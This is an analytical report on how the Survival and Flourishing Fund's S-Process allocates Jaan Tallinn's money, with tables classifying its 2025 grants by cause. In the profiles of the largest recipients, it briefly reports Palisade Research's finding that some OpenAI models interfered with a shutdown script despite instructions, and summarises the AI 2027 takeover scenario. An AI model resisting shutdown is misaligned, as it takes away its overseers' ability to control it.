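An applicant who accepts a matching pledge gets a better evaluation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that its algorithm takes into account the effect of the outside money needed to claim the pledge. If a $100,000 pledge pays $1 for each outside dollar, the organisation must raise $100,000 to claim it all, and ends up with $200,000. At 25 cents per outside dollar, it must raise $400,000 and ends up with $500,000. At $4, it needs to raise only $25,000. A lower rate therefore makes the pledge harder to claim but should boost the evaluation more, since each of Tallinn's dollars comes with more outside money.

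In the worked example, the boost could change which projects get grants. If the lab asks for its first $100,000 as a pledge at $1 for $1, and the software credits all of the outside money, a step for the lab is worth the sum of its first two values, which is 8 to A and 10 to B. If A, B and A then take turns in that order, A still gives both turns to the campaign, but B now chooses the lab over the biosecurity project. The lab gets $100,000 instead of nothing, and the biosecurity project loses its grant. The real boost may be smaller, because the outside donations might not arrive.

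Of the 29 matching pledges in the 2025 round, 22 were at $1 for every dollar raised. FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, chose 25 cents per dollar raised. At that rate, FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million from other donors to claim its full $719,000. A rate that low makes most sense for a group that already expects large donations.

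The scheme is weakest when donors would have given anyway, because the boost then rewards an applicant for money that the pledge did not attract. The boost also favours applicants with well-connected fundraisers over those who have only SFF to ask. SFF can reasonably reply that organisations probably won't find other donors unless they have to look for them.

### Where Tallinn can steer

Tallinn can influence a round before it starts, while it runs and after the Recommenders finish. The table separates the powers that SFF has described from guesses about how he uses them.

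| Point of influence | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Published priorities | SFF points applicants to them and says they play a guiding role | How much they affect a Recommender's curves |
| Choice of Speculators | Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses them | That they tend to share his judgement |
| Choice of Recommenders | SFF draws up a list of candidates together with the Funders and invites people | That he could insist on someone or rule someone out |
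| Size of the round | In late 2023 the Funders and Recommenders determined the target for SFF's own recommendations | That he decides how far a round exceeds its estimate |
| Reliance on each Recommender | He sets a curve for each one and adjusts it during the round | That he has particular grants in mind when he does so |
| Conversation | Funders and Recommenders may talk outside the procedure as much as they like | That such talks change anyone's curves |
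| Final adjustments | He can alter the amounts before deciding on the grants | Which amounts he has altered |
| Completing the grants | Some recommendations may lapse if they are too difficult or slow for him to complete | That this could serve as a quiet veto |
| Grants outside the result | He can fund anything the round did not endorse, and has made a grant on his own during a round | How often something he learned in a round led him to do so |

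The grant Tallinn made on his own went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group of Max Tegmark, with whom he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), he gave the group $1 million before the round in the second half of 2023 was over, and the Recommenders then arrived at $223,000. He wasn't overruling them, since they hadn't finished, but their judgement made no difference to the grant because SFF pays the larger amount.

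Tallinn's final adjustments are harder to assess because SFF's published figures already combine the Funder's choices with the Recommenders'. In 2024 and 2025, SFF divided each applicant's total among the Tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Apart from rounding, these parts add up to the total, with no separate entry for changes Tallinn made at the end. He may have made hardly any, or the software may have spread them over the other entries. A Track's figure therefore may not be exactly what its Recommenders wanted.

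His published priorities are probably the weakest of these controls, because Recommenders may ignore them. Choosing the Recommenders and deciding how far to rely on each are probably the strongest. He doesn't need to tell Recommenders what to think if he can pick people whose thinking he knows, see how they would distribute the money, and then decide how much of it to give them. SFF replaces many of the Recommenders each time, which limits this control, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI ethicist Nell Watson and the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman all served in both 2024 and 2025.

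### Objections from people who have taken part

A Recommender who thinks a recommendation is a mistake can publicly disendorse it, and SFF marks it with one asterisk, or two if at least two people object. SFF listed no disendorsements for the second half of 2023. In 2024, a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, received two asterisks. In 2025, a $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received two, and a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology received one.

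A disendorsement doesn't block a grant. In the worked example, B could disendorse the halt campaign and it would still get its $200,000. SFF's reply is again that the process favours what at least one Recommender is excited to fund. That is a fair answer to someone who finds a grant dull. It is less satisfying to someone who thinks the grant will do damage, because the applicant still gets the full amount, with only an asterisk to warn the public. Tallinn can still reduce the grant in his final adjustments, so the objection may be most useful as a message to him.

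The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that in 2025 Recommenders crossed the boundaries between Tracks so much that the distinctions became less meaningful. The rules let every Recommender evaluate every eligible application. A separate budget for fairness or freedom therefore determines who will direct some of the money, but not what they will spend it on.

Some of the people who helped to build the S-Process software have since designed an alternative, Lightcone Commons, where several donors can rely on a shared pool of evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the platform, says that algorithms and applications it helped to develop have distributed more than $100 million through SFF and Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone complains that charities seeking money from philanthropists typically wait more than six months for an answer to an application, and SFF's rounds are no faster.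 To shorten the wait, SFF offers Speculation Grants, which arrive much sooner but are often a small part of what the applicant needs.

Lightcone's other complaint is about who pays. It argues that every charitable donor would like to go last, because if others have already funded the projects everyone likes, the last donor has more left for projects only they care about. Recommenders taking turns face the same temptation. In a variant of the worked example, A values the lab's first step at 11 instead of 5, and A has one step and B two. If A is honest, A's step goes to the lab, B spends both steps on biosecurity, and the campaign gets nothing. If A pretends the lab is worthless, A's step goes to the campaign and B pays for both biosecurity and the lab, so A's two favourites, the lab and the campaign, are both funded.

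Discussion offers some protection, since B would hear A talk about the lab and might wonder about the zero. Lightcone Commons instead has donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If A and B did the same, an honest A would pay only a third of the lab's $100,000 and would have about $67,000 left for the campaign. A would still gain slightly by lying, but less than without the split. Lightcone calls the method imperfect but good enough.

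Mowshowitz seems interested in the alternative too. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026), published in December, includes a fundraising letter for Balsa, a small policy group that he advises and helps raise money for. It also includes his own guidance for donors, which he said would focus on Lightcone Commons. Donors other than Tallinn have an obvious reason to prefer a platform that is open to anyone, and Mowshowitz's focus on it isn't a criticism of the S-Process.

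Mowshowitz's tie to Balsa reflects a problem any procedure of this kind would have, because the field is small and the people who know enough to evaluate it often work in it. In 2024 the Freedom Track recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute while Mowshowitz was one of its three Recommenders. SFF publishes amounts by Track and not by person, so the figures don't show whether he took part in that recommendation. In 2025 Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were Main Track Recommenders in a round that recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. All but $46,000 of that came from the Freedom Track, where neither of them sat, which is consistent with their having stayed out of it. Publishing each Recommender's figures would settle such questions. SFF already lets Recommenders release their own initial and final curves, as long as they protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous and respect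 applicants' privacy.

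## Three views of what delegation does to a donor's concerns

AI safety is a small field, so the Recommenders often know the applicants, and Tallinn knows many of the Recommenders. It isn't obvious whether people this close to him would weaken, broaden or repeat his concerns. SFF's organisers say they want to broaden its grants. Nobody seems to have argued in print that SFF weakens Tallinn's concerns or merely repeats them, so the case for either view has to draw on general criticism of AI safety funding and on an account that one Recommender published after a 2021 round.

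### Dilution

Suppose a donor believes that only a slowdown can prevent extinction. Even excellent safety research is nearly worthless to him if it doesn't slow the race between AI companies, because he expects them to build the dangerous system anyway. If evaluators spend half his money on such research, he loses half his influence on the problem.

Short timelines strengthen the argument. Michael Dickens, whom the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned to look for neglected work on AI risk, points out that research is most useful when there is plenty of time to apply it. Ideally, people would spend ten or twenty years developing a field of AI policy and then campaign for whatever consensus emerged. Tallinn expects dangerous AI in years rather than decades, so if he is right, much of that research would come too late.

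Dickens thinks a moratorium on frontier development would be the best outcome for preventing extinction, and that funders neglect advocacy. According to his report's summary, work on getting safety policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Both figures are rough, because Green-Lowe worked from LinkedIn data and Dickens says he hasn't seriously tried to measure the funding. The figures also describe the whole field, and SFF may be an exception, since its 2024 round recommended a grant for Green-Lowe's group.

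Evaluators may still favour research. The Recommender who wrote about the 2021 round said that applicants did better if they had a familiar story about how they would help and no obvious way of doing harm. A group could win approval fairly easily by promising policy papers on why unsafe AI is cheaper to build than safe AI. Approval is harder to win for a campaign to halt AI development, because it might alienate the officials it needs and some people would rather not be associated with it. Under SFF's allocation rule, one enthusiastic evaluator can still fund the campaign, but only by holding out against colleagues who expect it to backfire.

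Those colleagues may want a slowdown too. Dickens believes that much past advocacy did backfire, because telling people how important AI was encouraged them to build it. He thinks campaigners can avoid this by talking about the danger instead, and his research found that peaceful protests increased public support. But he admits that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and that he doesn't understand why. An evaluator who turns down a pause campaign may therefore share Tallinn's goal but doubt that the campaign would help.

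The argument also works only if the donor is more single-minded than Tallinn seems to be. He wants a moratorium, but he hasn't said that everything else is useless. Some research directly supports a pause, such as the work Dickens wants somebody to do on what infrastructure a government would need to enforce one. Tallinn also sees the proposed grants before he pays for them. He has kept using the S-Process for years, so either he doesn't think it dilutes his concerns much, or he prefers some dilution to evaluating all the applications himself.

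### Broadening

Tallinn's best reason for wanting other people's judgement is that his own has changed so often. If he had put all his funding into small research groups, his first guess, he would now regret some of it.

He can't count on finding out in time which guess was right. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a survey of the donors and organisations that work on extreme AI risks, Campos and Schiff observe that some of the harms may only appear in the future, which leaves funders with little feedback on their strategies. Unlike a charity that distributes malaria nets, which can count cases of malaria, a donor trying to prevent extinction can't try again if a strategy fails.

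Uncertainty alone doesn't justify spreading the money, though. Suppose a donor has $10 million and thinks there is a 70% chance that a campaign for a slowdown is what matters and a 30% chance that technical research is. Either would do equal good if it were the right one. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, he should give everything to the campaign, because it is more likely to be the right one.

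The answer changes if returns diminish, for example if each doubling of an approach's budget adds the same benefit. If the campaign gets x million dollars, the donor wants to maximise 0.7 log x + 0.3 log(10 − x). The next dollar is worth 0.7/x if it goes to the campaign and 0.3/(10 − x) if it goes to research, and these are equal at x = 7. He should give $7 million to the campaign and $3 million to research, in proportion to his confidence in each.

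Diminishing returns also depend on what other donors have given. If others had already given $20 million to research and nothing to the campaign, the donor should put his whole $10 million into the campaign. So if Dickens is right that funders neglect advocacy, diminishing returns are a reason for a donor who favours a pause to concentrate on advocacy. Diminishing returns favour whatever has had too little money so far, although people usually cite them as a reason to spread money widely.

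A donor could also make this calculation himself, so delegation is justified only if the evaluators know something he doesn't. The 2021 round offers some evidence that they did. The Recommender who wrote about it persuaded one more organisation to apply, Emergent Ventures India, which makes grants to promising people in that country. The stronger evidence is that each Recommender alone would have returned a substantial part of the budget for lack of good uses, but together they allocated nearly all of the $9.6 million.

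SFF also argues, in *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026), that some values that would benefit everyone currently happen to sound left-wing or right-wing, so a panel that seeks bipartisan consensus will tend to neglect them. SFF therefore gives freedom and fairness their own reviewers, who hold those values strongly. It regards both values as necessary steps towards reducing later risks from AI, so it sees the Tracks as still addressing the concern about survival. In the Theme rounds, SFF goes further and says explicitly that it wants to diversify the organisations it funds and expand the range of causes.

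Tallinn made a similar point in his 2026 interview on Manifold. He said that people who joined AI safety early selected themselves by worrying about something abstract, so they tend to be far from typical. He thought a broader coalition of people who worry about AI would help society through the next few years. His remark supports a more varied panel of evaluators, and perhaps grants to groups that reach new audiences, but it only weakly supports spending on other causes, such as climate change.

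### Reproduction

A sceptic would reply that Tallinn mostly delegates to people who already think as he does. Two of the four named Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. Its founder, Yudkowsky, drew Tallinn into the subject of AI risk, and Tallinn said in 2026 that he had never seen Yudkowsky be completely off base. A third recommender, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge researcher whom Tallinn calls a friend.

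Recommenders also have reasons to stay close to the donor's views. In 2021 the organisers said the goal was long-term survival and flourishing, as the funders would understand it, and Tallinn made himself available for questions. The Recommender who described the round felt torn between judging applications independently and guessing what Tallinn would think, since it was his money. Anyone who strayed too far from the donor's views could lose most of their budget in that round and their invitation to the next.

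The applicants and evaluators may share a culture even if nobody tries to please Tallinn. Campos and Schiff trace this culture to three overlapping movements: transhumanism, which welcomes a future beyond present human limits; the rationalist community around LessWrong; and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied many of the field's basic concepts, including "alignment". Campos and Schiff think rationalist culture is partly responsible for the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", a phrase they take from the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

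The 2021 round seems to support this. Most of the money went to organisations that described themselves as part of effective altruism, although SFF has no formal tie to the movement. Insiders knew that the round existed and how to apply. The Recommenders had little time, so they relied heavily on impressions they already had, and they trusted people they knew. The Recommender who reported all this, and who does not identify as an effective altruist, concluded that the movement had largely captured the round.

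Some facts point the other way. In 2021 Tallinn chose the candidates, but the final selection was partly random, and he deliberately included different perspectives and both newcomers and people who had served before. SFF has also funded some of the field's critics. Campos founded SaferAI, a grantee, and Lazar heads the Australian National University laboratory that received the unusually large Speculation Grant in 2024, though that grant reflects a Speculator's enthusiasm more than the Recommenders'.

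The main weakness of the reproduction argument is that Tallinn's views now differ from the field's. Campos and Schiff describe a movement that treats AI mainly as a technical problem and depends on elites, whereas climate and animal campaigners presented their causes early on as social problems. Tallinn's own strategy in his first decade was roughly this technical, elite-dependent one. A typical panel from his circle might therefore reproduce his concerns of 2015 and dilute those of 2026, while a panel full of people from MIRI, which wants an international halt, would favor his 2026 concerns. Knowing only that the panelists come from his circle is not enough to predict the grants.

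### The unilateralist's curse

In 2021 the Recommenders found uses for the money that none of them would have found alone, but their combined list would also have included each person's mistakes. In 2016 the Oxford researchers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general form of this problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It can arise when several well-meaning people can each take an action without the others' consent and have to estimate whether it would do good or harm. If the action happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. The more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

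In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so it becomes known despite the others' caution.

Suppose twelve grant evaluators judge two projects independently. One project is harmful, and each evaluator has a 10% chance of mistakenly wanting to fund it. The other is good but unusual, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of seeing its value.

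| Who must favour the project | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator working alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of the twelve | 72% | 99% |
| At least seven of the twelve | less than 0.01% | 4% |

If one supporter is enough, the good project almost certainly gets funded, but the harmful one also gets funded about 72% of the time. A majority rule blocks nearly all harmful projects and nearly all unusual ones. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend something in between, which they call a principle of conformity. They argue that people in this position should give weight to the others' judgement and be less willing to act alone.

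SFF's rule is less extreme than "any one of the twelve". Each Recommender has a limited budget, so a project must look better than the alternatives, not just better than nothing. This limit helps less when money is plentiful. In 2021 there was so much money that an applicant often only had to persuade one Recommender that a grant would be better than leaving the money unspent, which brought the rule close to the middle row of the table.

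The curse also matters only if projects can do harm. If the worst outcome is waste, an over-optimistic Recommender only loses some money. Tallinn evidently thinks harm is a real possibility. When a critic on LessWrong asked him whether the safety work he had funded made up for the AI development he had invested in, he replied that sign uncertainty (uncertainty about whether a project does good or harm) is a recurring topic in the debates of SFF's rounds.

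Those debates can get general. In 2021 the Recommenders discussed whether scientific progress and economic growth were bad because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. They agreed to count both as good, though less so because of that worry, unless a project would speed up AI specifically. The applicant Ought was building AI tools to help with research. The Recommender who described the round initially thought these tools would do harm by helping people produce superficial papers faster without helping them think. After hearing from others, the Recommender decided that Ought was probably good on balance and stopped trying to prevent colleagues from funding it.

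Such discussion works as a loose principle of conformity. Several organisations that somebody wanted to fund in 2021 got nothing after others called them harmful. At first, any Recommender could also keep a grant off the public list, but couldn't stop the grant itself. The group unanimously gave up this right, because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every grant on the list. The Recommender who reported this later suggested letting people enter negative scores, and starting with the grants that most of them would have made alone. SFF's public disendorsements and its Synthetic Mean Recommender now have a little of the same effect.

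The broadening argument has a drawback, because a more varied panel will find more that Tallinn would have missed but will also make a wider range of mistakes. The table assumes that the evaluators make independent mistakes. If all twelve had read the same essays and made the same mistakes, they would behave more like one evaluator. The harmful project's chance would then fall back towards 10%, but the good project's chance would also fall, towards 30%.

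For a donor who wants a pause, the curse applies to both sides of the argument. An over-optimistic Recommender might fund research that helps companies build stronger models, or a campaign that turns politicians against regulation. Requiring wider agreement would reduce both dangers, but it would probably also stop many pause campaigns from getting money, because contested projects like these depend on a single enthusiast.

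### Where the three views disagree

People who hold these views can agree on how the S-Process works and still expect different grants from it.

| Factual question | If delegation dilutes | If delegation broadens | If delegation reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the money go? | Much of it goes to work that does little to prevent extinction or slow AI | It goes to several approaches, most with a plausible link to survival | It goes mainly to people and approaches Tallinn already favours |
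| Do his specific priorities survive? | They get little unless he sets money aside for them | They get money alongside good projects missing from his list | Recommenders fund them in ordinary rounds without special instructions |
| Who causes the breadth? | Recommenders who are pursuing their own interests | Recommenders who find what he would have missed | Tallinn and the organisers, who asked for it |

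*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of that year's 89 recommended organisations, found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Evaluators therefore didn't dilute Tallinn's concerns in the simplest way, by funding mostly unrelated causes. But "AI" covers both a campaign to stop frontier development and a laboratory whose discoveries might speed it up, so the grants need to be sorted by how each would affect the risk of extinction and the AI race.

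Tallinn's specific priorities are a stricter test of whether delegation preserves his concerns, because a panel could spend everything on AI and still ignore certified data centres, off-switches and a pause. If Recommenders chose such work from a general pool of applicants, delegation preserved that priority. But if Tallinn or SFF first created a separate budget for it, the grants show what he wanted and much less about what Recommenders would have chosen without that budget.

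The same caution applies to the breadth of SFF's grants. No animal welfare charity applied in the 2021 round, and the Recommender who described that round would have considered one irrelevant to the fund's purpose. In 2026 SFF opened a round for animal welfare, and the organisers were to choose Recommenders with expertise in the subject. Grants from that round will make SFF's list more varied, but the decision to fund animal welfare came before any of those Recommenders had read an application.

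## How much of the money goes to preventing extinction and slowing AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.64 million in its 2026 Main Round, more than in any earlier round. It had expected to spend $10 million to $20 million on the Main Track, and *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors in the field, estimated that SFF would likely give about $30 million over the whole year. The increase over 2025 came from the second Funder, Dustin Moskovitz, since Tallinn's share appears to be about $34 million, almost exactly what the 2025 round recommended from him alone.

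The 2025 round is therefore the cleaner test of what happens when Tallinn delegates, because he was its only Funder.

### Sorting the 2025 grants

The classification below is this report's own, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes almost every grant as "general support". Each of the 88 entries in SFF's 2025 table counts in full toward one group, based on the recipient's main work.

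An organisation counts as seeking a halt only if it publicly asks governments to stop frontier AI development. A staff member's opinion isn't enough. Groups that lobby, sue, campaign or mainly address the public count as advocacy, even if they also do research. Think tanks, standards groups and academic governance centres count as policy research. Both can constrain companies, but separating them lets readers check the complaint that funders neglect advocacy.

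| Group | Entries | Recommended | Share | Part listed as Matching Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking a halt or ban | 1 | $1.61M | 4.7% | $1.39M |
| Advocacy, law and public persuasion | 13 | $7.19M | 20.9% | $1.18M |
| Policy research and standards | 19 | $7.70M | 22.4% | $1.89M |
| Technical safety research | 16 | $4.62M | 13.4% | $1.62M |
| Evaluation and forecasting | 4 | $3.50M | 10.2% | $0.93M |
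| Field-building | 10 | $3.57M | 10.4% | $1.72M |
| Biosecurity | 3 | $2.31M | 6.7% | $0 |
| Other | 22 | $3.83M | 11.2% | $0.11M |
| Total | 88 | $34.33M | 100% | $8.83M |

Field-building means training researchers, bringing them together, or running the services they share. The next table lists the recipients so that readers can move any they think are in the wrong category.

| Group | Recipients |
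|---|---|
| Seeking a halt or ban | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| Advocacy, law and public persuasion | AI Lab Watch, AI Policy Institute, Amplifying AI Safety, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Center for Humane Technology, CivAI, Encode AI, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Legal Safety Lab, OAISIS, Palisade Research, Secure AI Project, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism |
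| Policy research and standards | AI & Democracy Foundation, AI Standards Lab with Holtman Systems Research, BERI-CLTC Collaboration, Centre for AI Security and Access, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Effective Institutions Project, Forethought, Foundation for American Innovation, ILINA, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Modeling Cooperation, Oxford China Policy Lab, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, Rethink Priorities' AI strategy team, SaferAI, Simon Institute, The Future Society |
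| Technical safety research | ACS Research, AFFINE (two grants), Center for AI Safety, CORAL, David Lorell, Eisenstat Research Program, EthicsNet, FAR AI, Flourishing Future Foundation, James Payor, John Wentworth, Live Theory, Meaning Alignment Institute, Timaeus, a University of Toronto group |
| Evaluation and forecasting | AI Futures Project, METR, Metaculus, Sage Future |
| Field-building | AI Safety Camp, Alignment Ecosystem Development, Catalyze Impact, Centre for Effective Altruism, FABRIC, Lightcone Infrastructure, MATS, PIBBSS, Seldon Labs, Singapore AI Safety Hub |
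| Biosecurity | Panoplia Laboratories, SecureBio, SecureDNA |
| Other | The remaining 22 entries |

The round fits Tallinn's account of the danger well. The six groups that deal with AI total $28.2 million, or 82% of the money, and adding biosecurity, which he ranked as the second greatest threat, brings the share to 89%. The AI figure is at the bottom of the $28.2 million to $30.6 million range in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That analysis used the recipients' websites and sometimes assigned an organisation two causes, whereas this report puts young or obscure organisations with no obvious main activity under "Other". The largest of those are Medronho ($564,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000).

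In the rest of "Other", Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, would get $667,000, and the Vitalism Charity Project, which wants to defeat ageing, would get $220,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk ($200,000) works mainly on futures with extreme suffering, which Tallinn considers a low concern. Compassion in Machine Learning ($83,000) tries to make AI systems care about animals. None of these grants is large, and a donor who cared only about extinction could accept them as a result of letting other people choose where the money goes.

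Less of the money goes to slowing AI than to preventing extinction. Only 4.7% goes to an organisation that calls for a stop to frontier development, as Tallinn himself has. The share rises to 26% if advocacy is included, and to 48% if policy research is included too. So even on a broad definition, about half of the money goes to work that doesn't directly restrict AI companies.

Still, 26% is high by the standards of the field. Michael Dickens estimated that work on getting safety policies adopted receives less than a tenth as much money as research. In SFF's 2025 round, the halt and advocacy groups together received 71 cents for every dollar that went to technical and policy research. His estimate and the SFF figure can both be right, because SFF is a small part of the field. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Cari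 Tuna, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. SFF's entire budget was less than a tenth of that amount.

### Where the doubtful cases matter

Several recipients could reasonably go somewhere else. The table shows what happens to a group's share of the round when they do.

| Change | Group | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the AI Futures Project as seeking a halt | Halt | 4.7% | 10.6% |
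| Count the AI Policy Institute and Palisade as well | Halt | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Treat Palisade as an evaluator and Tarbell as ordinary journalism | Advocacy | 20.9% | 15.4% |
| Treat the Foundation for American Innovation and SaferAI as advocates | Advocacy | 20.9% | 24.1% |
| Count PIBBSS and MATS as technical research | Technical | 13.4% | 17.2% |

The halt group's share is by far the most sensitive to how organisations are classified, since the group contains only one. The AI Futures Project is the hardest to classify. Its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would qualify it under most definitions, but it came in July 2026, after the Recommenders had finished, and they were funding a group of forecasters. The AI Policy Institute and Palisade give people reasons to want a slowdown, but neither is primarily a campaign for a ban. If all three are counted, almost a fifth of the round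 supports slowing AI, compared with less than a twentieth if only organisations that explicitly demand it are counted.

Halt, advocacy and policy groups together receive 48% of the money. Moving groups between advocacy and policy research doesn't affect this share, which changes only if a reader disagrees about whether an organisation is trying to influence the rules. Excluding Palisade and Tarbell lowers it to 42%, and including the AI Futures Project raises it to 54%, so "about half" is a fairly safe description.

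The classification sorts grants by their main activity, so it can't show whether a grant has the effect its group suggests. A policy institute might persuade a government to build AI faster to beat China. Technical safety research might make AI companies' products more reliable and thus more profitable, which is one of Tallinn's own worries. His doubts about whether such work helps or harms apply most directly to the 13% of the round that went to technical research.

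### The six largest recipients

Six organisations account for $9.22 million, or 27% of the round. Three of them mostly try to change what people believe about AI.

The AI Futures Project received the largest recommendation, $2.035 million. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which an American company uses AI agents to automate its own AI research, and a superintelligence follows within about a year. In one ending the AI kills everybody, and in the other the company slows down in time and keeps control. Tallinn gives a very similar account of a company automating itself, and he mostly defers to this forecast on timing. The evaluators thus gave the most money to the forecasters he trusts most, which suggests that the grants reflect his concerns, although a panel with no connection to him could easily have picked the same group because *AI 2027* was probably the most widely read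 forecast of the year.

The AI Policy Institute ($1.635 million) polls Americans about AI and takes the results to politicians and journalists. This fits Tallinn's hope that popular demand will make it easier for governments to act. But he has also pointed out the difficulty that people don't bring up AI unprompted, and a poll that asks them about AI is bad at detecting that problem. The institute can usefully tell a senator that voters would support a rule, but their support in a poll doesn't mean they are demanding it.

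Palisade Research ($1.133 million) demonstrates dangerous things that AI systems can do. In 2025 it reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a script meant to shut them down, even when they were told to allow the shutdown. Tallinn says he likes demonstrations that AI companies have no interest in giving, and this is a very clear example. But misbehaviour in a test doesn't show that a model could survive outside one, so the result supports his worry about AI's motives more than his worry about its abilities.

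All three recommendations came before Tallinn announced, in April 2026, that he was turning his attention from lawmakers to the public. He may already have been considering that change when he decided how much to rely on each Recommender. If not, the Recommenders moved in that direction before he did.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $1.607 million. It spent most of its first two decades on the mathematics of alignment, then concluded that the research would not be finished in time. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made their case to the public in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's governance researchers work out how an international halt could operate, starting with the off switch. MIRI is the only large recipient that matches Tallinn's views on the danger, the remedy and the means of enforcement. But he has declined to endorse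 its treaty over other plans, so the grant supports a more specific proposal than he has committed to.

Lightcone Infrastructure ($1.311 million) is harder to match with any of his concerns. It runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. On its Lightcone Commons site, it calls such work "opinionatedly neutral" infrastructure, meant to let people share ideas and coordinate despite strong disagreement. LessWrong hosts arguments for a pause as well as rebuttals from people who work for AI companies. A grant to Lightcone helps the community that took the risk of extinction from AI seriously before almost anyone else did, but whether it slows AI depends on what that community does next.

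SecureDNA ($1.5 million) provides free software that companies making synthetic DNA can use to check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. The aim is to stop people from ordering the parts of a pandemic virus by post. The screening protects people whether a biologist or an AI designed the sequence, so it would remain useful if a pause failed. The grant clearly matches the threat Tallinn ranks second, and it is the largest in the round that does nothing specific about AI, which he ranks first.

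Few recipients work mainly on the six measures in Tallinn's published priorities. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Legal Safety Lab come closest to working on liability, and together they received $251,000. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a second set of priorities, added by 2026 alongside the original restrictions, for constructive uses of AI: assisting human intelligence, healthcare, "positive moralities", safety specifications for AI and controls in hardware. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which works on aligning AI with human values, would be a reasonable match for the second set, but its work would not slow AI down. More grants will therefore fit Tallinn's priorities under the newer list, without any more money going to a pause.

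### Money recommended and money paid

At the time of the announcement, much of the $34.33 million was still only a recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already paid out $6.15 million through Speculation Grants. Another $18.47 million was awaiting payment, and $9.71 million depended on recipients finding matching donations. The individual pledges in the table add up to only $8.83 million of that $9.71 million, because the other $0.88 million had started as Speculation Grants and the fund doesn't say whose they were.

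The matching condition affected MIRI most. Of its $1.607 million, $1.392 million was a Matching Pledge that would pay one dollar for each dollar raised by 31 December 2025. At most $215,000, the amount of its Speculation Grant, did not depend on matching. Excluding the listed pledges lowers the halt group's share of the round from 4.7% to 0.8% and raises advocacy's share from 21% to 24%.

Applicants choose whether to ask for a pledge, so MIRI's pledge doesn't mean that the Recommenders had doubts about it. But because a pledge comes with a boost, $1.607 million slightly overstates their enthusiasm. Most of Tallinn's money could also support a halt only if someone else backed one too.

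The recipients together needed to raise about $15.4 million to claim every pledge in full. Four organisations that had chosen a rate of 25 cents per dollar accounted for $9.1 million of that. The last deadlines passed on 30 September 2026, so recipients have either claimed the money or lost it.

Speculation Grants shift the total slightly in the other direction. Seven recipients had already received a combined $0.59 million more than the round recommended for them, and they kept the difference. One was the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety legislation that would restrict AI companies. Speculators, who made their decisions before the full round, had awarded it $520,000, while the round recommended $383,000.

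### Pause campaigns

The best-known campaigns for a pause, PauseAI US and ControlAI, do not appear in SFF's table of results for 2024 or 2025. PauseAI US organises protests and lobbies Congress for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. ControlAI, which began in Britain, asks politicians to prohibit superintelligence.

SFF warns that each table contains most of its recommendations, not all, and that it may add more. However, the 88 entries for 2025 add up to $34.33 million and the 80 entries for 2024 add up to $19.01 million, which match the totals SFF announced. A recommendation for either campaign could be missing from the tables only if it were also missing from those totals.

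In 2024, PauseAI US received several Speculation Grants from SFF, but then nothing from the round itself. Its director, Holly Elmore, wrote that autumn that the result had surprised her and that the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year.

The published figures seem to leave out Speculation Grants to applicants that received no recommendation. SFF reported $0.85 million in Speculation Grants above the amounts recommended in 2024, and seven organisations in the table account for all of it. The tables therefore understate what SFF has given to pause campaigns, though probably not by much, because most of the Speculation Grants listed that year were for $10,000 or $20,000.

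One innocent explanation for a campaign's absence is that it didn't apply. SFF doesn't name unsuccessful applicants, so this could be true of ControlAI, and of PauseAI US in 2025, but it can't be true of PauseAI US in 2024.

The 2024 round did not run short of money either. It distributed $19.86 million, including Speculation Grants, although SFF had expected to distribute at most $15 million. PauseAI US was seeking about $150,000, less than 1% of the amount distributed, to keep operating until the middle of 2025.

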